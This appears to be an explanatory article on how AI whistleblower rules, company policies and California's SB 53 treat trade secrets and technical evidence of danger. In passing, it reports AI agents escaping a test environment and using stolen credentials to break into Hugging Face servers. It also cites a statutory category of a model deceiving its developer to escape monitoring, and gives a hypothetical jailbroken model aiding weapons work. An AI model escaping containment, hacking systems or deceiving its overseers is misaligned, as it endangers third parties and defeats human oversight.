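# How AI Whistleblower Provisions Treat Trade Secrets and Confidential Technical Material

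## Concerns, technical detail and trade secrets at an AI developer

AI whistleblower provisions are rules and commitments that protect people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) when they report a danger or a breach of law. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test their most capable systems before release, so their staff may learn of a danger well before outsiders do. Much of the evidence is in test results, internal messages and computer files that the company treats as confidential. This raises the question of whether an employee who may report a danger may also hand over the technical material that shows it.

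*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), an open letter of 4 June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which have no legal force of their own. California's SB 53, a state law since 29 September 2025 (reprinted in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), protects certain employees at developers of the largest models when they report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a federal bill of 15 May 2025, was still awaiting a vote in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed it. Article 87 of the EU AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of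 AI Act infringements.

### Four terms

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a case that helps define the terms. Internal testing shows that a model, with a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that defeats its safeguards), is very effective at helping someone make a biological weapon. The company decides to release it anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government.

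An employee's *concern* is the statement that a danger exists, without the material that would prove it. The *technical detail* is non-public material about how the system works or performs, such as the prompts that defeated the safeguards, the model's answers and its scores. The two can overlap, since even the sentence "the model failed its weapons test" reveals a test result.

*Confidential information* is any non-public information that a contract or company policy requires an employee to keep secret. The contract is usually a nondisclosure agreement, which technology companies often draft broadly. The employer decides what counts as confidential, and the information need not be valuable.

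*Trade secret* is a narrower term, covering only information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and kept secret by reasonable measures. Legislation defines the term, in the US through the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) and in Europe through the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

| Element | US federal test | EU test |
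|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Not generally known to, or readily ascertainable through proper means by, another person who could obtain economic value from it | Not generally known among, or readily accessible to, people in the circles that normally deal with such information |
| Value | Independent economic value, actual or potential, that comes from the secrecy | Commercial value because the information is secret |
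| Precautions | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret |

The US statute's test for a trade secret is close to the one in *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. The statute combines secrecy and value in one clause, while the instruction lists secrecy as a separate step. Almost every US state also has a statute much like the federal one. The US definition covers both tangible and intangible information, so an engineer who describes a training method from memory can disclose a trade secret without copying a file.

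### Sorting what a developer holds

The table below applies these definitions to the material an employee of an AI developer is most likely to have. The entries are estimates because each case depends on the contract, the precautions the company took and what it has already published.

| Material | Confidential information? | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores (results of tests of what a model can do) | Yes, until published | Uncertain; stronger if the scores would guide a rival's research |
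| Internal messages | Usually | Depends on the content; a message may quote a secret method or only record a disagreement |
| Incident logs | Usually | Mixed; the fact of an incident is a weak candidate, details of the company's systems a better one |
| Prompts and outputs | Yes, if from internal tests | Mixed; a costly private test set may qualify, an answer that any user could obtain probably not |
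| Training methods | Yes | Very likely |
| Source code | Yes, unless published | Very likely, unless published |
| Model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine a model's outputs) | Yes, unless published | Very likely, unless published |

A company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can no longer call them secret. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they deploy a new frontier model. The information in these summaries is no longer confidential, though the underlying logs and test questions may be.

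The upper rows are the difficult cases, and they also tend to contain the evidence of danger. Suppose an unreleased model gave usable weapons advice in a third of its trials. The tester's nondisclosure agreement almost certainly covers that figure. Whether the figure is also a trade secret depends mainly on its value, because the company has presumably protected it and outsiders do not know it.

The employer has some basis for claiming trade secret protection. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, calls the economic value test relatively easy to meet and counts research findings among what can qualify. He cites an Iowa Supreme Court formula that covers information that would be useful to a competitor and would require cost, time and effort to duplicate. Scores comparing several training approaches could fit that description, since they would save a rival the expense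 of running the same experiments.

The single finding that the model is dangerous fits the definition of a trade secret much less well, because a rival cannot build anything with it. Disclosure would certainly hurt the company with customers and regulators, but the history of the US definition suggests that avoiding this harm counts for less than keeping something useful from a rival. Before 2016 the statute referred to information not generally known to "the public". Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who can obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. They argue that a company's safety processes could be trade secrets if they give it a competitive advantage, while a finding of substantial risk need not be one. They advocate for the federal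 bill and cite no court ruling on this point, so their argument is plausible, but an employer could contest it.

In Europe the employer's argument is somewhat stronger. Under the preamble of the European Union directive, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, and disclosing a damaging test result could cause such harm. But the same passage requires a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential, and it is doubtful that a company has such an interest in hiding a serious danger from the authority responsible for addressing it.

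A safety finding can be confidential without being a trade secret. The distinction affects which legal claims a reporter could face.

### Punishment and liability

An employer may punish an employee who reports, by dismissal, demotion or the loss of promised shares. It may also sue them for breaching the nondisclosure agreement or disclosing a trade secret. LawAI notes that employees who disclose trade secrets can face criminal charges as well.

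*Retaliation protection* forbids an employer from penalising someone for a protected report, and it usually gives that person a claim for reinstatement or compensation. *Immunity from liability* stops a court from holding that person liable for the disclosure. A legislature can grant either one without the other.

Suppose the tester sends a government agency the complete test file. If the law only bans retaliation, the company may not dismiss her for the report, but it can still sue her over the file. She might answer that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, though she would have to win that argument in court, paying her own costs in the meantime. If the law only grants immunity, the company's suit fails, but she can still lose her job. The U.S. Senate bill bans retaliation and has no clause on trade-secret liability. A 2016 federal immunity shields some confidential disclosures to officials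 and attorneys from liability but does not ban dismissal. The European Union directive requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim where the respondent revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, but that exception does not address dismissal either.

Some whistleblower laws make a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against a protected report, which defeats a claim for breach of contract. A trade-secret claim may survive because, under the United States Code, a duty of secrecy can arise from the circumstances in which a person learned the secret. Employment can create that duty even when the written agreement is unenforceable.

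Liability can also begin before anyone receives a report. Both the US and EU definitions treat wrongfully acquiring a trade secret as a violation separate from disclosing it, and the EU directive explicitly covers unauthorised copying of documents or electronic files. An employee who is allowed to read a file at work may therefore take a legal risk by forwarding it to a private account, whatever they later do with it.

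An employer often does not need to claim that a trade secret was disclosed to dismiss an employee. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, stating that they had violated policies on handling "sensitive information". The researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, and the facts are still in dispute. The company's stated reason required only a breach of internal policy, so an employee who removes technical details from a document before sharing it cannot be sure that the employer will consider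 it harmless.

### Why companies guard the detail and why reporters need it

Developers have serious reasons for secrecy, most obviously competition. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's weights and algorithms by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research, since competitors would soon have the results. Weights need particular care because anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model without paying to train it.

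Some detail is also dangerous in itself. In the weapons example, the prompts that prove the danger also show how to reproduce it. Publishing them could help the people the tester is worried about, and this objection would hold even if the company had no commercial interest in keeping them secret.

These reasons weigh most heavily against disclosure to the public or to competitors, and less heavily against a confidential report to an authority. Wilson and colleagues propose that employees should be free to give trade secrets to oversight bodies, with public disclosure still prohibited. They point to a US safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals under which employers must make trade-secret information available for incident investigations and compliance audits, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*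 (2025) favour a designated government office or hotline, partly because secure handling would reduce the risk of secrets leaking to competitors. Some risk would remain, because an agency's copy of a sensitive file could also be stolen.

Wilson and colleagues also consider the fear of leaks overblown, since there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets in ways that harmed a company. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because if employees expect to be sued or dismissed, few will disclose anything, and few cases will be known even if the underlying risk is large. The same report quotes an AI employee who believed that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements" they had signed.

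Whistleblowers include technical detail because a bare concern is hard to check. Hilton and colleagues wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, with only weak obligations to share it with governments. An official who receives one sentence of warning therefore has little to compare it with. The official can ask the company, but that alerts the company to the report and lets it choose what to show. Evaluating such risks also takes expertise, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the California agencies concerned need access to specialists to do it. Detail can also protect the whistleblower. The US texts protect people who reasonably believe what they report, and a tester who can produce the scores can more easily show that her belief was reasonable.

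In the weapons example, the scores, a short description of the test and a message showing that managers knew of the result would probably justify an investigation. The weights would add little at that stage, and the working prompts could wait until the agency had a secure way to receive them. A rule that protected disclosure of those three items but excluded the weights would meet most of the developer's objections with little burden on the reporter.

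A whistleblower cannot always leave out the trade secret, because sometimes the secret is the thing in dispute. Three whistleblowers at Theranos, a US blood-testing company, came forward with information proving that its technology did not work, which they could hardly have done without discussing the technology. An employee who believes that an AI developer has rigged a safety test is in the same position, since the proof lies in how the company built and ran the test, and the company may well regard that method as a trade secret.

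## The 2024 right-to-warn principles and what companies did with them

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI until April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he left. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, about 85% of his family's net worth.

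OpenAI's exit agreement permanently barred departing employees from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's earned equity and would not. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from them, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee.

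None of this changed the confidentiality agreement that Kokotajlo had signed when he joined OpenAI, and he pointed out at the time that he was still not completely free to speak. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts, whereas a confidentiality agreement restricts the disclosure of information. A former employee released only from non-disparagement may therefore call the company reckless but may not publish the test result that led them to think so.

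*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objected to both restrictions. Eleven of its thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. The letter called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI required its consent before anyone disclosed confidential information to federal authorities, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over NDAs*. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the federal bill, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company's agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. AIWI found no public record of any SEC action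 on the complaint.

### What information each principle covers

The letter contains four principles but no definitions. William Saunders, a signatory and former OpenAI research engineer, supplied some in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, which assigns a type of information to each principle. The other twelve signatories did not sign his reading.

| Principle | Who may receive the concern | Information covered, as Saunders reads it | Limits in the letter itself |
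|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Anyone | Public facts and personal opinion | Criticism must relate to risk |
| 2. Anonymous reporting process | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets | No mention of confidential information or trade secrets |
| 3. Open criticism | The public, the board, regulators or an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to the concern, minus trade secrets and other intellectual property | Trade secrets must be "appropriately protected" |
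| 4. Public disclosure as a last resort | The public | All confidential information related to the concern | Other processes must have failed; no "unnecessary" release |

Under principle 1, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by withholding benefits an employee has already earned. The letter does not limit this principle to public facts, as Saunders does, but his reading fits its subject because a ban on disparagement can silence true statements that reveal nothing private. The tester in the weapons example could say she left because she thought the company was careless, but she could not use principle 1 to publish the finding that the model gave usable weapons advice in a third of its trials.

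Principle 2 would give current and former employees a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns. Its wording covers only "risk-related concerns", so an employer could argue that the process excludes technical detail. Saunders would allow any confidential information related to the concern. Principle 4 supports his position. In it, the signatories accept that employees should use the anonymous process first, because reports should not release confidential information unnecessarily. That reason would make little sense if the process could not receive confidential information.

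Saunders adds that the independent organisation should have a duty to protect what it receives, and that employees should not be able to use the process to pass on intellectual property unrelated to any concern in the hope that it leaks. He also wants each report to reach all recipients at the same time, so that a single board member cannot suppress it.

The more technical detail a report contains, the harder it is to keep the employee who submitted it anonymous. If only five people could open a test file, an employee who submits it narrows the suspects to five. Principle 2 contains no promise against retaliation, so an employee identified this way would have to rely on another principle or the law for protection.

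Principle 3 extends the permitted audience to the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly say in internal discussions that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. These remarks reveal nothing about how the technology works, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement stops an employee from repeating them outside the company. Principle 3 would allow the employee to repeat them publicly.

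Principle 4 protects people who publicly share "risk-related confidential information" after other processes have failed. Confidential information normally includes trade secrets, so Saunders's view that principle 4 covers all of it is the natural reading. The signatories wrote a trade-secret condition into principle 3 but left it out of principle 4, which weakens any argument by a company that the condition was meant for every public statement. Principle 4 instead limits disclosure to what is necessary, whether or not the information is a trade secret.

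### "Appropriately protected", "adequate process" and "unnecessarily"

Saunders reads principle 3's protection of trade secrets as a requirement to leave them out of any disclosure. The wording would also allow an employee to disclose a secret under safeguards, for example to a regulator that keeps the file confidential. Because the condition applies to every recipient in principle 3, including the company's own board, Saunders's reading would prevent an employee from discussing a secret training method with the company's directors, which would be strange. The safeguards reading is therefore more plausible for the board and regulators, but Saunders's is more plausible for the public, because a secret that anyone can read has lost its protection.

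Saunders defines a trade secret more narrowly than the US statute does, as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, weakening the company's competitive advantage. Under his definition the tester could publish the one-in-three figure, but under the statute her employer could at least argue that the figure has economic value. The phrase "other intellectual property interests" adds a further difficulty, because employers commonly own the copyright in documents that their staff write at work. A company might therefore object to the publication of an internal memo even if it has no technical content.

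"Adequate process" is even vaguer. The letter specifies anonymity and three recipients, but sets no deadline, no standard of investigation and no test for when the process has failed. In one of Saunders's examples, an employee hears nothing within the 30 days that company policy allows for a response, then talks to a reporter while keeping the confidential information to a minimum. He considers this proper, but thinks it would be improper to skip an existing process and post about the concern on Twitter with intellectual property included.

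It is easy to tell that the process has failed when a company doesn't respond. But a company is more likely to reply on day 29 that it has considered the concern and disagrees. The employee may think the process failed, while the company thinks it worked. Saunders writes that nobody should need the option of going public if the other processes are "fair and responsive", but he doesn't say who would decide whether they are. He acknowledges that the principles are not laws and that any company adopting them would have to work out more of the details.

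The last sentence of principle 4 says that where no adequate process exists, employees keep the freedom to report "their concerns" to the public, but it does not mention confidential information. Under a literal reading, an employee whose company has no reporting process has a weaker claim to publish technical detail than one whose company has a process that failed. The signatories probably did not intend this, but a company's lawyers could argue for that reading.

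What counts as "unnecessarily" depends largely on the purpose of the disclosure. The tester can warn the public with a plain description of the result, but she might need to share the prompts that defeated the safeguards to convince sceptical outside researchers. Neither the letter nor Saunders's commentary addresses detail that is dangerous in itself.

### What the companies adopted

AIWI reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate" was crucial and pointing to the company's anonymous hotline. The statement did not commit OpenAI to the principles. Google did not answer press enquiries.

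Companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement. Anthropic began removing such terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and announced that it would not enforce the existing ones. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said it has no non-disparagement clauses except in specific mutual agreements. It also said its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure, with exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators. Meta, by contrast, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Her case does not concern an AI safety report, but it shows that at least one large developer still enforces non-disparagement agreements.

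OpenAI's written policy is the most informative on technical detail, partly because two versions are public. In the earlier version, OpenAI (2024) said it did not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns to government agencies or from giving them "documents or other information". In January 2026, the company replaced this with a longer Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). Staff are now "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", need not tell the company first, and are protected from retaliation if they act in good faith. The policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm, so an employee need not allege that anyone broke a law.

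OpenAI's new policy no longer includes the earlier wording about documents. It mentions giving "information" to the California Attorney General's hotline, but only as an example. Its list of misconduct includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law".

This does not prove that OpenAI meant to narrow the protection. A regulator can hardly assess some concerns without documents, and a company policy cannot cancel statutory rights. But in the 2024 version OpenAI told employees it would not prohibit them from handing over a file, whereas in the 2026 version it tells them they may report the concern and leaves them to work out from the law whether they may take the file that proves it.

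In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes more openly between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It says that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures", and cites national security as the reason. The exception for protected disclosures is important, but its scope depends entirely on what the law protects. OpenAI has in effect adopted the trade-secret condition of principle 3 without the last resort in principle 4. The policy's European Union appendix acknowledges that public disclosure may be protected there in limited circumstances, but this describes EU law and is not an additional promise by the company.

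Google's position is harder to establish because the Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy for Google DeepMind, whose staff follow its parent company's general code of conduct. Google tells employees in that code that they can report a suspected violation of law to an internal helpline or a government agency, and it prohibits retaliation for reports of possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. It also tells them to "take steps to keep our trade secrets and other confidential intellectual property secret". They may give confidential information to outside parties only as needed and under a nondisclosure agreement. A later copy of the code, in the German parliament's lobbying register, has the same wording on reporting.

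The code does not explain how these rules fit together. An employee reporting a crime to an agency would presumably not have to ask the agency to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but the passages on confidentiality do not make that exception. The invitation to contact an agency covers violations of law, so it would not clearly help the tester if releasing the dangerous model were legal.

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing severe risks from its models. Meta makes its full whistleblower policy available only to staff. It is also developing a procedure that would send reports of catastrophic risk to an internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. xAI has no public policy but has said that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.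 The Future of Life Institute found no public policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

The institute also scores the content of the policies from 0 to 10. Three of its items bear on the right-to-warn principles:

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
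| Protects reports of AI risk to external AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Protects responsible disclosure to the media if other channels fail or danger is imminent | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The other five companies score 0 on all three. The scores are rough. Google's rest on its survey answers, which outsiders cannot check against a published policy. OpenAI scores 0 on a separate item for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes a hotline that offers it. OpenAI's survey answers also need care. It chose the fullest option when asked whether it protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, then noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies.

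None of the three items measures whether an employee may disclose technical details. A company could score 10 for its exception to confidentiality agreements and still treat copying an evaluation file as theft.

Even a generous internal policy may give employees little to enforce. AIWI points out that such policies create legal rights only if they do so explicitly, and that US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which contains such protections, in September 2025.

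### Outside evaluators and the October 2026 dismissals

Three of the four principles name an "appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise" as a recipient of concerns. Saunders wants such an organization for cases where no regulator exists or the regulator lacks expertise, and he would require that the company give it no incentive to play down problems. He imagines it telling the public, without giving details, that it has received several confidential concerns and believes the company is behaving irresponsibly.

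None of the three legal texts lists private organisations of this kind as a separate category of recipient for protected reports. SB 53 and the federal bill list public authorities and people inside the company, and in the EU a disclosure to civil society is protected only if it meets the conditions for public disclosure. Saunders's own example of an independent organisation, a government body with technical expertise, would fit the legal texts better. OpenAI's policy likewise lists agencies, legislators and law enforcement as outside authorities, but no expert organisation.

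Companies already give outside experts a good deal of technical detail. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had provided the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with prototype safeguards and non-public information about the design of its monitoring systems. It had also given the nonprofit evaluator METR early access to a new model. In these cases the company chose the recipient and approved the disclosure, whereas the right-to-warn principles would let the employee make those decisions.

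The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni show why that matters. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August, according to the Associated Press.

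The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was. On 9 October, after the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust".

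The researchers dispute this. Korbak responded to the complaint about how he communicated with METR by saying that talking to METR was his job, and he said he had received no further explanation. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also reports that the researchers say working with external safety groups was part of their roles.

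Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can assign someone to work with an evaluator and still object to a particular document or conversation. Without knowing what the researchers shared, an outsider cannot say whether it included a trade secret, or whether any of them was raising a concern rather than doing routine work with METR. Principle 3 would protect them only if they were raising a risk-related concern and had kept trade secrets appropriately protected.

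Under OpenAI's policy, the question is instead whether the company had authorised the disclosure. METR is not a government authority, so the freedom to report to outside authorities does not obviously apply. An unauthorised disclosure could count as misconduct, whatever details Balesni had removed first. An employee in this position depends on how the employer later describes what the job allowed them to disclose.

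The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

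These agreements give outside experts closer access to the evidence than the signatories of the 2024 letter could have expected. But OpenAI's right to redact is wider than the trade-secret condition in principle 3, because an embarrassing test score can be confidential without being a trade secret. The redaction terms govern what evaluators may publish, but they do not settle what an employee may tell an evaluator on her own initiative. A tester who gave her file to METR would still need either her employer's permission or a law that protects her.

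## California's SB 53 and the trade-secret exception beside it

California law would not protect a tester who gave her file to METR, but it may protect her if she sends it to the state's Attorney General. How much protection she gets depends on her job. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which cover employees who handle the most serious AI risks and have no trade-secret exception. Colleagues without such duties must rely mainly on the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), an older law for all industries that does have a trade-secret exception.

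### Who may report, what and to whom

Section 1107.1(a) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, though with newer models there are probably more now. A frontier developer may not use a rule, policy or contract to stop a covered employee from disclosing certain information, and may not retaliate against a covered employee who discloses it.

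A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident. The first is someone accessing, altering or copying a model's weights, resulting in death, injury or property loss. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is a loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

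Commentators disagree about how many people this definition includes. LawAI points out that stolen weights can cause property loss, so anyone who works on information security could count. A narrower reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, considers the definition quite narrow.

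The wording gives the broader reading some support. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents twice. When someone steals model weights, the definition that governs companies' own incident reports requires death or bodily injury, while the Labor Code definition also accepts property loss, which brings in more security staff. A company's notices may also help show who is covered, because it must notify all covered employees of their rights. An employee who received a personal notice could argue that the company regarded them as covered, although a poster addressed to the whole office would be much weaker evidence.

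The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs, except to someone who predicts a catastrophe. This conflates two parts of the statute. The list of incidents determines which jobs qualify an employee for protection, and an employee can be responsible for the risk of an incident that has never happened. A separate clause determines what the employee may report.

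Under that clause, the information must disclose either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That Act is the part of SB 53 that requires safety publications and incident reports.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes information from the model that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

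LawAI criticises this threshold as high and hard to calculate, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not meet it. The threshold also makes technical detail more important, because to have good grounds for a report, the tester needs to know that the model's help was expert-level and that its answers were not already public in similar form. An official checking either point would probably need to see some of the answers.

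The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses the danger or violation, not proof that the release would kill 50 people. The same phrase appears in section 1102.5. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes an appeal under that older section by an employee who had complained of unequal pay that the law did not forbid. A jury found for the employee and the trial judge overturned the verdict, but the appeal court reversed the judge because the section protects a reasonable belief even if it is mistaken. A court would probably read SB 53 the same way.

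Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI notes that if the company identifies an employee who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause, that employee has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1(a).

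A covered employee may report outside the company to the Attorney General or any federal authority, or inside it to a manager with authority over the employee or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The second question matters little, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway and the section elsewhere refers to a hotline that California's Attorney General runs.

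The list does not include the press, outside evaluators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. LawAI points out that employees can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. But section 1102.5 has the trade-secret exception, so an employee may have weaker protection when giving a file to that office than when giving the same file to another state office.

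A manager who already knows the test result can also be a valid recipient. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Whistleblower Statute Protects Employees* (2023) describes a bartender who complained to a nightclub's owner that she had not been paid for three shifts. The owner fired her. The court held that an employee can "disclose" something under section 1102.5 even if the recipient already knows it. SB 53 uses the same verb, so the tester should be protected if she writes to the manager who ordered the test.

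### Whether "information" includes technical detail

Section 1107.1 does not specify whether a report may contain a trade secret. It also has no clause that gives the employee immunity from a trade-secret claim.

Much of the wording favours an employee who hands over technical detail. The section protects the disclosure of "information", while the second right-to-warn principle mentions only "concerns". The information must itself disclose the danger, which a test score usually does better than a general warning. The ban on contracts that prevent reports also favours this employee, because the contract most likely to prevent a report is a nondisclosure agreement, which exists mainly to protect this kind of detail. The ban also covers enforcing a contract, so it should apply to agreements that employees signed before SB 53 became law. The Legislature also instructed courts to construe the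 act liberally.

Other parts of SB 53 set rules for handling trade secrets in employees' reports. Officials must strongly consider trade-secret risks before they pass a report to another agency, and the Attorney General must leave trade secrets out of the annual summaries. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public-records requests. These rules make more sense if the legislature expected some reports to contain trade secrets legitimately than if it was only guarding against employees who included them without permission.

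The drafters also copied much of section 1107.1(a) from section 1102.5 but left out section 1102.5's trade-secret exception. Courts often treat such omissions as deliberate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes a knowledge gap between AI companies and outsiders, and says that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate the companies' models without insider information. This suggests a reason for the omission, since warnings without technical details would do little to close that gap.

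An employer would reply that the section does not mention copying documents, which is different from disclosing information. The company could say that it dismissed the tester for downloading a file against company policy and had no objection to her report. But once she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Her copying of one file is hardly an independent reason if she did it to make the report.

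Copying a whole project folder would be much harder to defend. Seyfarth Shaw's *Second Shot at Anti-SLAPP Motion Fails in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2017) describes a former beer worker who took his employer's documents to use in a planned lawsuit. He relied on California's litigation privilege, which protects some statements and acts connected with a lawsuit, but the court refused to extend it to taking the documents. He had given the information to his own attorneys, not to an agency, so the ruling applies only loosely to whistleblowers.

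The lack of immunity is a more serious problem. The ban on enforcing contracts should defeat a claim that the tester breached her nondisclosure agreement, but a trade-secret claim can rest on a statute instead of a contract. Section 5(c) of SB 53 provides that the act does not relieve anyone of duties under other law or limit existing rights and remedies, so an employer could argue that its right to sue over a trade secret is one of those remedies.

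The tester could answer that the lawsuit is retaliation. SB 53 lets her ask a court for a temporary order if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. A separate federal immunity may also protect her from liability.

Her position is weakest for details that do not themselves show the danger. If a court judged the file as a whole, it could protect everything sent with one alarming score, even the model's weights. If it judged each item separately, it might not protect the description of the test, which reveals no danger by itself but which an official needs to interpret the score. A sensible middle course would protect whatever a reasonable employee believes an official needs in order to understand and check the danger. That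 would cover the score, description and message, but probably not the weights or an unrelated training method.
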